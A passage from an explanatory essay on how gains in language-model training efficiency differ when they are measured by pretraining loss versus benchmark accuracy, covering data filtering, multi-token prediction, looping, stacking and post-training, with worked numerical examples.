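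### When each recipe has its own curve

Now suppose that the new recipe's models score better than the old recipe's at the same loss, perhaps because the new training data resembles the exam more closely. In the formula, the midpoint of the new recipe's curve moves from a loss of 2.3 to 2.35. The old recipe's curve and the losses of both recipes stay the same.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy, old recipe | Accuracy, new recipe | Gain by loss | Gain by accuracy |
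|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 25.0% | 25.4% | 4 | 5.2 |
| 10^22 | 37.6% | 62.5% | 4 | 6.8 |
| 10^24 | 87.3% | 94.8% | 4 | 12 |
| 10^26 | 97.0% | 98.5% | 4 | 46 |

At 10^22 FLOP, the new recipe scores 62.5% with a loss of 2.35. To match that score, the old recipe needs a loss of 2.30, which takes 6.8 times the compute. At every scale, the shift lets the new recipe match the old one's score with a loss 0.05 higher, and the old recipe needs more compute to make up that difference as its loss nears the floor. The improvement is therefore constant when measured by loss but grows quickly with scale when measured by the exam.

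A shift in the other direction can make an improvement look like a setback. With the new recipe's midpoint at 2.25, the gain measured by accuracy is 2.4 at 10^22 FLOP and 1.5 at 10^24. At 10^26 it is 0.67, so the old recipe would need less compute than the new one to reach the same score.

### Scores near chance or the ceiling

Even when the recipes share a curve, loss and accuracy can give different gains, because benchmark scores are noisy and parts of the curve are almost flat. The next table shows the gain a researcher would calculate if the new model's score were one standard error too low or too high. It again uses the shared curve and a true gain of 4, and it assumes that the exam has 400 questions and that the researcher knows the old recipe's curve exactly.

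| Training compute (FLOP) | New model's true accuracy | Gain if the score is low | Gain if the score is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 25.3% | undefined | 19 |
| 10^22 | 55.1% | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 10^24 | 92.5% | 2.6 | 7.0 |
| 10^26 | 97.8% | 1.0 | 51 |

The estimate is reasonably good in the middle of the curve and nearly useless at either end. At 10^20 FLOP, a model can score below 25% by chance, but the old recipe's curve never goes that low, so no estimate can be calculated. The two recipes' true scores there differ by about a quarter of a percentage point. If the errors in their scores are independent, a researcher would need more than 200,000 questions to make that difference twice its standard error.

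Real benchmarks add to the problem at the upper end of the accuracy range. Some of their questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys, so the true ceiling is somewhere below 100%. Krajewski and colleagues therefore offer a version of their law with an adjustable ceiling.

A poorly chosen curve causes even larger errors than noise. The error is small between measured points but can be very large just beyond them. Suppose the researcher has trained the old recipe only at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, with losses of 2.83 and 2.50 and scores of 26.1% and 37.6%, and draws a straight line from loss to accuracy. The line reaches the new model's score of 55.1% at a loss of 2.00, which gives an estimated gain of about 700, when the true gain is 4. If the old-recipe models were trained at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP instead, the new model's score would lie between theirs, and a straight line would give an estimate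 of 3.6.

### Sudden jumps in ability

On some tasks, accuracy stays at chance over a wide range of budgets and then climbs. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern on four of twelve tasks: MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Accuracy on all four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, while accuracy on the other eight rose steadily from the start.

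Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps come from the scoring rule, not from a sudden change in the model. Suppose a task's answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.5, it answers 0.1% of the questions correctly. At 0.8 the score is 11%, and at 0.95 it is 60%, so the score seems to jump even though the model improves gradually at predicting tokens.

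In reply, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two measures that give partial credit: the probability the model assigned to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all the options. By both measures, the models did no better than guessing until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score improved before that point but did not fall below 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

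This is good evidence that partial credit does not remove every jump. Models may still improve before the threshold in ways that both measures miss, because both depend on how the model divides its probability among the listed options. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, instead measured the loss on the text of the correct answer. For one model that never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this loss still fell along a smooth curve.

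For efficiency estimates, the cause of a jump matters less than whether the score keeps changing with compute. A steep curve still gives the correct gain. In the ten-token example, the old recipe matches the new one's score exactly when it matches its probability per token, so both measures give the same gain. A flat stretch cannot be converted into a gain, whether it comes from the scoring rule or the model. Suppose a task has a threshold at a loss of 2.2. Under the invented law, the old recipe crosses it at 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP and the new recipe at 5.7 × 10^22, so at 10^23 FLOP only the new recipe would score above chance. It would seem to have gained a new ability, although its compute-equivalent gain is still 4. Before a model reaches the threshold, researchers can use the loss on correct answers instead, but they are then measuring the gain by loss rather than accuracy.

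### Studies with one source of data

The best-known evidence for a shared curve also comes from Du and colleagues. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, and scored each model about every 43 billion tokens. They then trained 28 smaller models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens each. On each task, models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On HellaSwag, the rank correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.996, where −1 would mean that lower loss always came with higher accuracy.

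All of these models used the same corpus, tokenizer and architecture. Their training differed only in the balance between model size and amount of text, and in the settings that go with it. The results therefore suggest that the efficiency gain from correcting this balance, which Ho and colleagues put at a factor of 4 for the largest models of the time, should be about the same whether measured by loss or by accuracy. They provide no evidence about gains from better data or a new architecture.

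Du and colleagues also looked at LLaMA and Pythia, model families from other developers, and again found that loss predicted scores within each family. But each family could follow a different curve. Du and colleagues acknowledge that losses from different training corpora are not directly comparable, and suggest measuring every model's loss on the same public text, which would test whether the families share a curve. They also cite earlier work in which lower loss did not always bring better performance when the corpus changed.

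*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (July 2026) varies the training data slightly. It trains models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on documents from a single corpus. Some models read the same documents many times, while others also read paraphrases that a small language model had written in styles such as questions, tables and FAQs. For each task, the repetition runs and the paraphrase runs fell on one curve, so training on text in question form made no visible difference to how well these models answered questions at a given loss.

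The paper's conclusion that validation loss predicts downstream capability regardless of training setting is too broad, because every model had the same type of architecture and all the paraphrases came from the same source documents. The evidence also consists of plots, where a small shift between two curves is hard to see. At 4.5 bytes per token, the shift of 0.05 in the worked example is only 0.016 bits per byte, yet it raised the gain at 10^22 FLOP from 4 to 6.8. To support an efficiency estimate, a study would have to report the smallest gap between the curves that its experiment could detect.

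In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) changed other parts of the recipe. They trained models on only 200 million tokens, with up to 30 times the usual weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small), and averaged the predictions of several models. They chose these methods to reduce validation loss, and the best combination also scored 9% higher on average on three tests of science and common sense than their best model without the stronger penalty. Loss and accuracy therefore improved together, but this doesn't show that averaged models and single models follow the same curve from loss to accuracy, because accuracy would also rise if they followed two separate curves.

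### Studies that changed the data

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined the 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' work and found that only 18 (39%) closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. This figure is weaker evidence against loss-based estimates than it seems, because Lourie and colleagues count S-shaped improvement as irregular. S-shaped curves are hard to extrapolate, but a researcher who has measured one can easily use it to convert loss into accuracy.

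Their other irregular tasks are a bigger problem. On some, accuracy rises and then falls as the loss improves, so one score corresponds to two losses. On others, the scores have no trend or are so noisy that they are almost useless for inferring the loss. Part of this irregularity comes from the test setup. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the models of Gadre and colleagues but improved smoothly in a second group of models, which were tested with a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second group, but only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses.

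Lourie and colleagues also tested more directly whether recipes share a curve, by comparing models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection. They measured each model's loss on held-out C4 text and on held-out code in 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on code, the curves separated, and the C4 models scored much better despite having a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which group scored higher at a given loss depended on the held-out text.

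Both comparisons used the same models and task scores, and only the text used to measure loss changed. Whether two recipes share a curve therefore depends partly on which held-out text the researcher chooses. Even with the same text, two recipes may fall on one curve for HellaSwag and on separate curves for CoQA.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested which model and training choices affect the relationship between loss on general text and loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they compared models that differed in one respect at a time. Changing the training data altered the relationship substantially. Changing the tokenizer or architecture had little effect, and changing the model size, context length or optimizer settings had almost none.

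For example, two of their models, both 417-million-parameter versions of Llama trained on about 8 billion tokens, each have an average loss of 3.58 on five general texts. One was trained on C4 and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational web pages. The table gives their losses on correct answers, where lower is better.

| Benchmark | Trained on FineWeb-Edu | Trained on C4 |
|---|---|---|
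| MMLU (exam questions) | 2.24 | 5.33 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 5.73 | 6.25 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 5.26 | 5.63 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 3.02 | 2.95 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 3.96 | 3.76 |
| Average | 4.04 | 4.78 |

Neither dataset is better when measured by loss on general text. The educational pages give much lower loss on the benchmarks' answers for MMLU, moderately lower loss for school science, and slightly higher loss for the two tests of common sense. MMLU accounts for about five sixths of the difference between the datasets' averages. The efficiency gain from switching datasets could therefore be large, small or negative, depending on the benchmark.

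The size of the gap can be estimated by comparing the C4 model with a smaller one of 365 million parameters trained on the same data. The larger model's loss is 0.09 lower on general text and 0.14 lower on the benchmarks. At that rate, the gap of 0.74 between the two averages corresponds to a difference of nearly 0.5 in loss on general text, about ten times the shift in the worked example. This calculation uses only one pair of models, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

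These results are losses rather than accuracies, which limits the conclusion. A model can assign more probability to both the correct answer and the wrong ones without becoming more accurate. The study shows that data changes the relation between general loss and task loss. Data probably affects accuracy too, but the size of that effect could be quite different.

The finding that architecture matters little is reassuring for comparisons such as the one between the LSTM and the Transformer, although Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test LSTMs. They compared Transformers with Mamba, a newer design that carries a memory forward as it reads. On two of the three training sets, the designs had similar losses on both general text and the benchmarks. On FineWeb-Edu, the larger Mamba model had a slightly higher loss than its Llama counterpart on general text (3.63 against 3.58) but a lower loss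 on the benchmarks (3.88 against 4.04). The smaller pair showed the same pattern. These differences are small next to the effect of data, but they could change the result of a comparison between two similar recipes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite an exception, a training method that gradually adds layers to a model, which does change how loss converts into accuracy.

The studies that found a shared curve drew all their text from a single source, so they conflict less than they seem to with the evidence against one. Loss and accuracy are likely to show similar gains from a better balance of model size and training text, and roughly similar gains from many architecture changes, provided the scores are well away from chance and the ceiling. There is no reason to expect them to agree on gains from better data. The factor of 10 in the speedrun essay is a data gain measured only on HellaSwag.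 In the comparison of C4 with FineWeb-Edu, one dataset gave slightly better HellaSwag scores while the other gave much better MMLU scores, so a different benchmark could have produced a very different factor in the essay.

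## Pretraining changes that affect loss and task scores differently

Pretraining loss gives every token of the held-out text equal weight, but a task may depend on only a small share of those tokens. Suppose that predicting 1% of the tokens requires finding a detail stated much earlier in the document. A training recipe that raises the loss on these tokens by 3 and lowers it on all the others by 0.03 leaves the average almost unchanged, but models trained with it will be much worse at answering questions about long documents.

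Models can also make equally good predictions in different ways. One model may have memorized that 17 + 25 is 42 while another has learned to add, and both will predict equally well on text that contains only memorized sums. A model's architecture and training make it favor some solutions over others, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu et al., 2023) found that language models trained on synthetic text can have the same pretraining loss but perform differently on downstream tasks. Later work on ordinary language models found effects large enough to change an efficiency estimate several-fold.

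### Training objectives

Multi-token prediction adds extra output layers, called heads, so that the model learns to predict several upcoming tokens at once instead of only the next one. The developer can discard the extra heads after training.

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, suggest why predicting several tokens at once might help with tasks. Some tokens are choice points that determine much of what follows, such as the first step of a proof, while others follow almost automatically. When a choice point is hard to predict, the tokens that depend on it are also hard to predict before the choice is made. If the model predicts n tokens at each position, a choice point gets a weight of n(n + 1)/2 in the training loss, compared with n for an ordinary token. For n = 4, the weights are 10 and 4. Training then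 emphasizes the choices that decide whether a program works more, and the many easy tokens that also count toward ordinary loss relatively less.

Gloeckle and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens of code to predict either the next token or the next four at once. They removed one ordinary layer for each prediction head they added, so the models were the same size. Predicting four tokens raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 30.0% to 33.8% on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and from 22.8% to 24.0% on HumanEval. Small models did worse when trained to predict several tokens. In 7-billion-parameter models trained on ordinary language, four-token prediction slightly lowered the average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

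*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) reports both next-token loss and task scores. Teoh trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 31.5 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, then discarded the extra heads and trained the models further on code or mathematics before testing them on those subjects.

| Measure | Next-token | Multi-token |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on FineWeb-Edu | 10.57 | 10.89 |
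| Loss | 2.358 | 2.388 |
| Average accuracy on eight general tasks | 56.75% | 56.80% |
| HumanEval, solved within 16 attempts | 28.9% | 31.7% |
| GSM8K | 47.7% | 48.6% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 24.8% | 23.2% |
| Billions of operations per training token | 8.16 | 10.28 |

The multi-token model predicts text worse but does as well on the general tasks and better on code. It also used 26% more compute, because Teoh added the heads without removing any layers. A rough conversion of these differences into compute, based on the next-token models with 689 million and 1.2 billion parameters, puts the compute-equivalent gain of multi-token prediction at about 0.6 by loss and 0.8 by average accuracy. Both are below 1, so for general tasks it would have been better to train a larger next-token model.

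Teoh traces part of the higher loss to a noisy component of the training signal from the extra heads. This component makes up about 80% of the signal that reaches the layers those heads share with the next-token head, and it tends to raise next-token loss. Removing it lowered perplexity to 10.74 and raised average accuracy to 57.3%. The gains become about 0.7 by loss and 0.9 by accuracy, which is still not enough to offset the extra compute.

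The loss penalty shrinks as models grow, from 0.048 at 167 million parameters to 0.030 at 1.2 billion, which fits Gloeckle and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit more. Results were less favourable in a larger replication, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025), which trained 7-billion-parameter models on 104 billion tokens of educational web text. The multi-token model scored below the next-token model on seven of nine general benchmarks. After further training on code, it solved more MBPP problems within 16 attempts (45.7% against 44.6%) but fewer HumanEval problems (35.2% against 36.2%). It scored lower on GSM8K (50.8% against 53.5%). Gloeckle and colleagues had pretrained their coding models on code from the start, which may explain why they found a clearer benefit.

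Zuhri and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction. It usually had a lower next-token training loss than the original version but scored only 7.5% on GSM8K. They suspect overfitting, which would not have been visible in the training loss.

Smaller studies suggest that multi-token prediction improves scores on some tasks and lowers them on others. *KORMo* (2025) compared it with next-token prediction at 1 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens. Next-token training had the higher average, but multi-token training did better on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and worse on PIQA and ARC-Easy. Teoh's standard multi-token model also did better on OpenBookQA and worse on the other two. The evidence for a general compute saving is weak, and wide adoption by developers adds little to it, because the extra heads also speed up text generation in the finished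 model.

UL2R, a method from Google, changes the objective only at the end of training. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues (2022) trained PaLM checkpoints further on the same data. The model was trained to continue a passage in half of the new examples and to fill in missing stretches of text in the other half. It could also attend to the given part of a passage in both directions, whereas PaLM reads only from left to right. For the 540-billion-parameter model, this took 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.16% more compute.

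A UL2R model trained with a total of about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP had about the same average score over 26 tasks as the finished PaLM, which used 2.5 × 10^24. Tay and colleagues put the compute ratio at about 2.35. They could not check it against loss, because the loss for filling gaps and the loss for predicting the next token measure different things.

This is by far the largest model in any of these comparisons, but Tay and colleagues were able to apply UL2R to only three of its checkpoints. On the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, the advantage narrowed toward the end of training. Some of the gain may also come from the very low learning rate that UL2R decays to, since lowering the learning rate alone tends to improve a checkpoint taken partway through training. Isolating the effect of the objective would require a control model trained with the same learning rates but ordinary next-token prediction.

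### Looped and stacked models

A looped model passes its input through the same layers several times. Four layers looped six times do as much computation as 24 separate layers but have a sixth as many layer parameters. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compared a 24-layer model of 1 billion parameters with models of 4, 6, 8 and 12 layers, looped to match its depth. Each model trained on 250 billion tokens.

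The looped models had worse perplexity than the 24-layer model for the same compute. They came much closer to it on reasoning tasks, and sometimes did better, but lagged on tasks that require memorized facts. Saunshi and colleagues conclude that many reasoning problems need depth (many sequential steps of computation) but not many parameters. Memorizing facts takes parameters, and so does much of what lowers perplexity.

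In their experiments with artificial tasks, a single layer used once could not add 32 three-digit numbers at all. The same layer looped twelve times got 99.6% of the sums right, nearly matching a model with twelve separate layers and twelve times as many parameters.

*CHASE* (2026) found the same split between perplexity and task scores in two other designs, LLaMA-2 and Mamba-2. The looped versions had worse validation perplexity than deeper models of equal compute, but their average downstream scores were competitive and in some cases higher. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026), which compares models by loss alone, ranks the plain looped model last of four designs, behind the ordinary Transformer. The four scaling curves have roughly the same slope, so nothing suggests more compute would change the ranking. A developer who chose designs by loss would reject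 looping, even for a model meant to solve reasoning problems.

Gradual stacking produces a similar effect in a model where each layer has its own weights. Training starts with a shallow model, which takes less compute to train, and the developer deepens it in stages by copying existing layers. *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning* (Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a variant called MIDAS that copies the middle layers.

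If the schedule has six stages, with depth proportional to the stage number i and training time proportional to i², the average depth is (1³ + … + 6³) / (6 × (1² + … + 6²)), or 0.81 of the final depth. Training at full depth throughout would therefore take 1.24 times as much compute.

At 8 billion parameters, MIDAS training used 1.26 times less compute than standard training and reached almost the same loss (1.844 against 1.841). The MIDAS model scored about the same as the standard model on questions answered from memory (21.8 against 21.1) and on questions with a passage to read (40.0 against 39.6), but it scored higher on mathematical word problems (43.1 against 34.9).

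Saunshi and colleagues think the cause is a resemblance to looping, because the copied layers are still similar to one another at the end of training. The result also depends on which layers are copied. An older version of stacking, which copies the last layers instead, scored 17.3 on word problems at 1.5 billion parameters, compared with 23.5 for standard training and 29.0 for MIDAS on the same schedule.

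These results can be converted into compute-equivalent gains by using the standard models with 2 and 8 billion parameters to estimate how scores rise with compute. This assumes that those two models trained on the same 500 billion tokens as the 1.5-billion-parameter models. On word problems, for example, the MIDAS model in the table scored 33.3, which is about 79% of the way from the 2-billion model's 27.1 to the 8-billion model's 34.9. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale, a standard model would need 6 billion parameters to match that score, and so 4 times the compute of a standard 1.5-billion model. The MIDAS model used 1.16 times less compute than the standard 1.5-billion model, so its gain is 4 × 1.16, or about 4.7.

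| Measure | Standard, 1.5 billion | MIDAS, 1.5 billion | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (lower is better) | 1.996 | 1.999 | 1.1 |
| Questions from memory | 13.2 | 12.5 | 1.0 |
| Questions with a passage | 33.3 | 34.8 | 1.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | 23.5 | 33.3 | 4.7 |
| Average over all tasks | 24.0 | 28.3 | 1.7 |

The exact figures are unreliable because the model sizes are rounded and the schedule in this table had the highest word-problem score of the five that Saunshi and colleagues tried at this size. The schedule that cuts compute by a factor of 1.24 gives a gain of only 2.3 on word problems. But the gap between loss and mathematics also appears in the larger models. The 2-billion MIDAS model scored 38.2 on word problems, more than the standard model with four times as many parameters, which implies a gain of at least 5. Measured by loss, the improvement would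 have been about a fifth in all of these cases.

### Architectures that improve loss more than reasoning

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many blocks called experts. This adds parameters without adding much computation per token, the reverse of looping. If parameters mainly help with facts and perplexity, as the looping experiments suggest, extra experts should lower loss and improve recall more than they improve reasoning.

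Jelassi and colleagues reported in 2024, and Nakamura and colleagues in 2025, that as the number of experts in mixture-of-experts models grew, recall kept improving but reasoning levelled off. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* ranks mixture-of-experts first of its four designs, but only by test loss. The factor of 2 that Gundlach and colleagues assign to mixture-of-experts in their loss-based total could therefore be too low for a trivia benchmark and too high for a mathematics exam.

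State-space models such as Mamba have a different weakness. A Transformer can look back at every earlier token in its context, while a state-space model compresses those tokens into a fixed-size memory, so it has difficulty copying a long list of phone numbers that a Transformer can copy easily. In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues found that Transformers were far better at copying and retrieving text, even in comparisons where perplexity did not show the difference. Few tokens in ordinary text require exact copying from far back, so the weakness hardly affects the average loss.

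Common benchmarks can miss it too, because their questions are short. This may be one reason Mayilvahanan and colleagues found only small differences between Mamba and Llama models on exam and common-sense questions. Comparing these architectures for work with long documents requires a test that uses long documents.

### Filtered and synthetic data

Changes in training data can make loss and task scores diverge more than any of the changes above. Ordinary web text includes product listings, cookie notices, menus and half-finished forum posts. Training on such text teaches a model to predict it, which lowers the model's average loss. A model trained only on carefully selected pages predicts the same material less well, but it has seen more explanations, worked problems and facts that come up in exams.

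Suppose the held-out text is 80% ordinary pages and 20% educational ones, and two recipes use the same compute but different data.

| Held-out text | Loss, unfiltered training data | Loss, filtered training data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pages (80%) | 2.60 | 2.65 |
| Educational pages (20%) | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| Average | 2.50 | 2.50 |

By average loss, filtering has a compute-equivalent gain of exactly 1. But the filtered model is much better at predicting educational text. If the loss on educational text follows a law like the invented one, with a floor of 1.3 instead of 1.7, the unfiltered recipe would need 6.8 times the compute to match it, since (0.80 / 0.60)^(1/0.15) = 6.8. An exam that depends on this kind of text could show a similar gain. With stricter filtering, the loss on ordinary pages might rise to 2.70 and the average to 2.54. Filtering would then look like a setback by average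 loss, with a compute-equivalent gain of 0.72, although the model would be just as good at predicting educational text.

Researchers cannot avoid this problem by measuring each model's loss on text from its own training set, because some text is easier to predict. Text written by another language model often has regular phrasing and few spelling errors, so its loss floor tends to be lower. A new model might have a loss of 2.20 on its synthetic training text, while an older model has 2.50 on web pages. Putting both numbers into the invented scaling law gives a gain of 23, even if the new model is no better at anything. In the extreme case, a model trained on one repeated sentence can reach a loss close to zero and learn almost nothing.

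Not every change to the data has this effect. The paraphrases in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, which kept the original subject matter, did not visibly shift the curve, while the switch from C4 to FineWeb-Edu, which changed the subject matter, had a large effect. At least in small models, the data's subject matter seems to affect the curve more than its style does.

The DataComp-LM project (2024) compares ways of filtering a common pool of web pages. Its 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, scored about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on an average of 53 tasks, with 6.6 times less training compute.

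The 6.6 figure reflects how long Meta trained its model as well as the gain from filtering. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 1,900 per parameter, while compute-optimal training uses around 20. Developers train small models this long because they are cheap to run, even though the last trillions of tokens improve them only slightly. Meta could probably have reached the same scores with less compute by training a larger model, even on the same data. Training one architecture on filtered and unfiltered text at several compute budgets and comparing the scores would give a cleaner estimate of the gain from filtering.

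Such ratios also omit the compute that developers spend scoring pages for a filter or generating synthetic text, because the usual training-compute figure leaves it out. This omission is minor if many later models reuse the data, but it can be important for a single training run.

### Is most progress data progress?

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that improvements in data account for most algorithmic progress. Developers used to train on messy web pages, but they now use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Epoch AI discusses the argument at length in its newsletter and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have data-related costs in the billions of dollars.

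The size of the efficiency gains also supports Millidge's argument. At 10-fold a year, the rate that the newsletter's author considers most likely, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Their architectures do not look different enough to account for that. The author adds that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by innovations that help only at larger scale.

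The author is still not convinced that the figures are consistent, because some studies find very fast progress even when they try to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on the outputs of stronger models. The exclusions may fail, since developers seldom fully disclose their data. Alternatively, something other than data may drive much of the improvement, or the measured rates may be too high.

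*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, attempts a breakdown for one case. It compares GPT-2 with nanochat, a small model that reaches the same score on CORE, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, which is about 600 times less. The essay suggests that this could be the product of four factors:

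- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 5 from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 from running the hardware more efficiently
- 8 from better data, because nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu and GPT-2 trained on pages linked from Reddit

The factor of 8 is a guess, obtained by dividing 600 by the other three factors, so any error in them changes it. The first and third factors reduce cost without reducing the number of operations, so algorithms and data together account for a 40-fold saving in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, the data factor of 8 is 56% of that saving, which would just about support Millidge. But according to the essay, learning algorithms may have improved by as much as 10 times since 2018. If the algorithm factor is 10 instead of 5, the data factor falls to 4, or 38% of the saving.

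A simple and more informative experiment would be to train models with the GPT-2 and nanochat recipes on each of the two datasets, then score all four models on CORE. This would measure the data gain directly and show whether it depends on the rest of the recipe.

How much progress comes from better data also depends on the metric. According to the essay, better data should improve benchmarks and practical uses but probably not perplexity. If so, data could account for more than half of the progress measured by exams and very little of the progress measured by loss on ordinary web text. Loss-based rates would then understate how quickly models are improving at the tasks developers select data for. Task-based rates would include those gains but would be weak evidence of progress on tasks that nobody selected data for.

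### Testing for a shared curve

A researcher can find out whether a change affects loss and tasks differently by plotting one against the other for both recipes.

1. Choose at least two held-out texts, including one that resembles neither training set, and measure loss in bits per byte.
2. Train each recipe at four or more budgets, so that the two sets of models cover overlapping ranges of loss. Use finished models, because a checkpoint taken while the learning rate is high may not be typical of its recipe.
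3. Score all the models on each task with the same prompts. If they are too weak to beat chance, use the loss on correct answers.
4. Plot score against loss and fit a curve to the old recipe's points only.
5. For each model trained with the new recipe, find the loss at which the old curve reaches the same score. Subtract this from the model's actual loss and call the difference δ.
6. Repeat a few training runs with different random seeds to see how much δ varies by chance.

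If δ is close to zero everywhere, the recipes share a curve and the gain measured by loss also applies to the task. A positive δ means that the new recipe's models do better than their loss suggests. The two gains are then related by

task gain = loss gain × ((L − E) / (L − δ − E))^(1/γ)

where L is the new model's loss, and E and γ are the floor and exponent of the old recipe's scaling law. In the earlier example of a shifted curve, L was 2.35 and δ was 0.05, so the gain rose from 4 to 6.8.

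It is best to group the tasks before looking at the results. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) sorts 18 tasks into four categories to test whether looped models lose on stored knowledge and gain on reasoning. An average over all the tasks could hide both effects if they cancelled out.

The published results for MIDAS are enough for a rough version of the test. The next table shows the score predicted for each MIDAS model from its loss, using straight lines between the three standard models. The smallest MIDAS model's loss is slightly outside the standard models' range, so its prediction extends the line.

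| MIDAS model | Loss | From memory: predicted | From memory: actual | Word problems: predicted | Word problems: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 2.009 | 12.8 | 11.7 | 22.8 | 29.0 |
| 2 billion | 1.929 | 15.1 | 15.7 | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| 8 billion | 1.844 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 34.6 | 43.1 |

For questions answered from memory, the MIDAS models stay within about a point of the standard curve, two above it and one below, so there is no good evidence that they follow a separate curve. On word problems, all three score 6 to 11 points higher than expected from their loss. The two larger models score above the best standard model, so no loss on the standard curve matches their results and δ cannot be calculated for them. Calculating it would require training a standard model with more than 8 billion parameters.

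## Post-training and reasoning gains that loss does not record

Stacking, looping and data filtering all change pretraining, so researchers can still compare the resulting models by loss, even if the comparison is misleading. Post-training further weakens the link between loss and task performance. A developer can train a finished base model with 1% more compute and get much higher scores in mathematics and programming, while its loss on ordinary text stays the same or gets worse.

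### Why loss misses these gains

Instruction tuning teaches a model which of the many plausible continuations of a request people want. Reinforcement learning moves further from text prediction, because a program that passes its tests earns the reward however it is written. This training also teaches reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer. But researchers measure loss from the probability the model gives the next token, without letting it reason first.

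Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its steps, is the clearest case of a gain that loss does not record. It changes no parameters, so the loss on held-out text does not change and the compute-equivalent gain measured by loss is 1. On GSM8K, Davidson and colleagues estimate the gain at about 9.

Post-training can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, which contains much besides good answers. Suppose that half the questions on web pages are followed by an answer and half by something else, such as another question or an advertisement. A base model that has learned these odds gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. An assistant that gives the answer a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of 1.52 on the same pages. If changes like this raised the overall loss of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP from 2.10 to 2.15, post-training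 would have a compute-equivalent gain of 0.46 under the invented scaling law, equivalent to losing more than half the training compute.

Loss does record the gains from some post-training methods. One method in Davidson and colleagues' survey lets a finished model look up similar passages while it predicts text. Measured by perplexity, its compute-equivalent gain is 43 on a WikiText dataset, 8 to 17 on C4 and close to nothing on a third dataset. Unlike most post-training, though, this method is designed to improve text prediction.

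### Converting a benchmark gain into compute

Without a usable loss, the researcher needs a curve from pretraining compute directly to benchmark scores:

1. Collect several models from one family that had no reasoning training, with their pretraining compute and their scores on the benchmark.
2. Fit a sigmoid from the logarithm of compute to the score.
3. Find the compute at which the sigmoid reaches the post-trained model's score.
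4. Divide by the compute used to train the model from which the developer started.

Take a four-option exam on which the family follows this invented curve:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 · σ(1.5 · log10(C / 10^25))

A model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 62.5%. After reasoning training it scores 85%, which is 0.8 of the way from guessing to a perfect score. The sigmoid equals 0.8 when its input is 1.386, so log10(C / 10^25) is 1.386 / 1.5, or 0.92, and C is 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Reasoning training therefore raised the score as much as using 8.4 times the training compute would have.

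The fourth step leaves out the compute used for post-training. This omission was small for the first reasoning models, but if a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the gain in the example falls to 4.2.

### The first reasoning models

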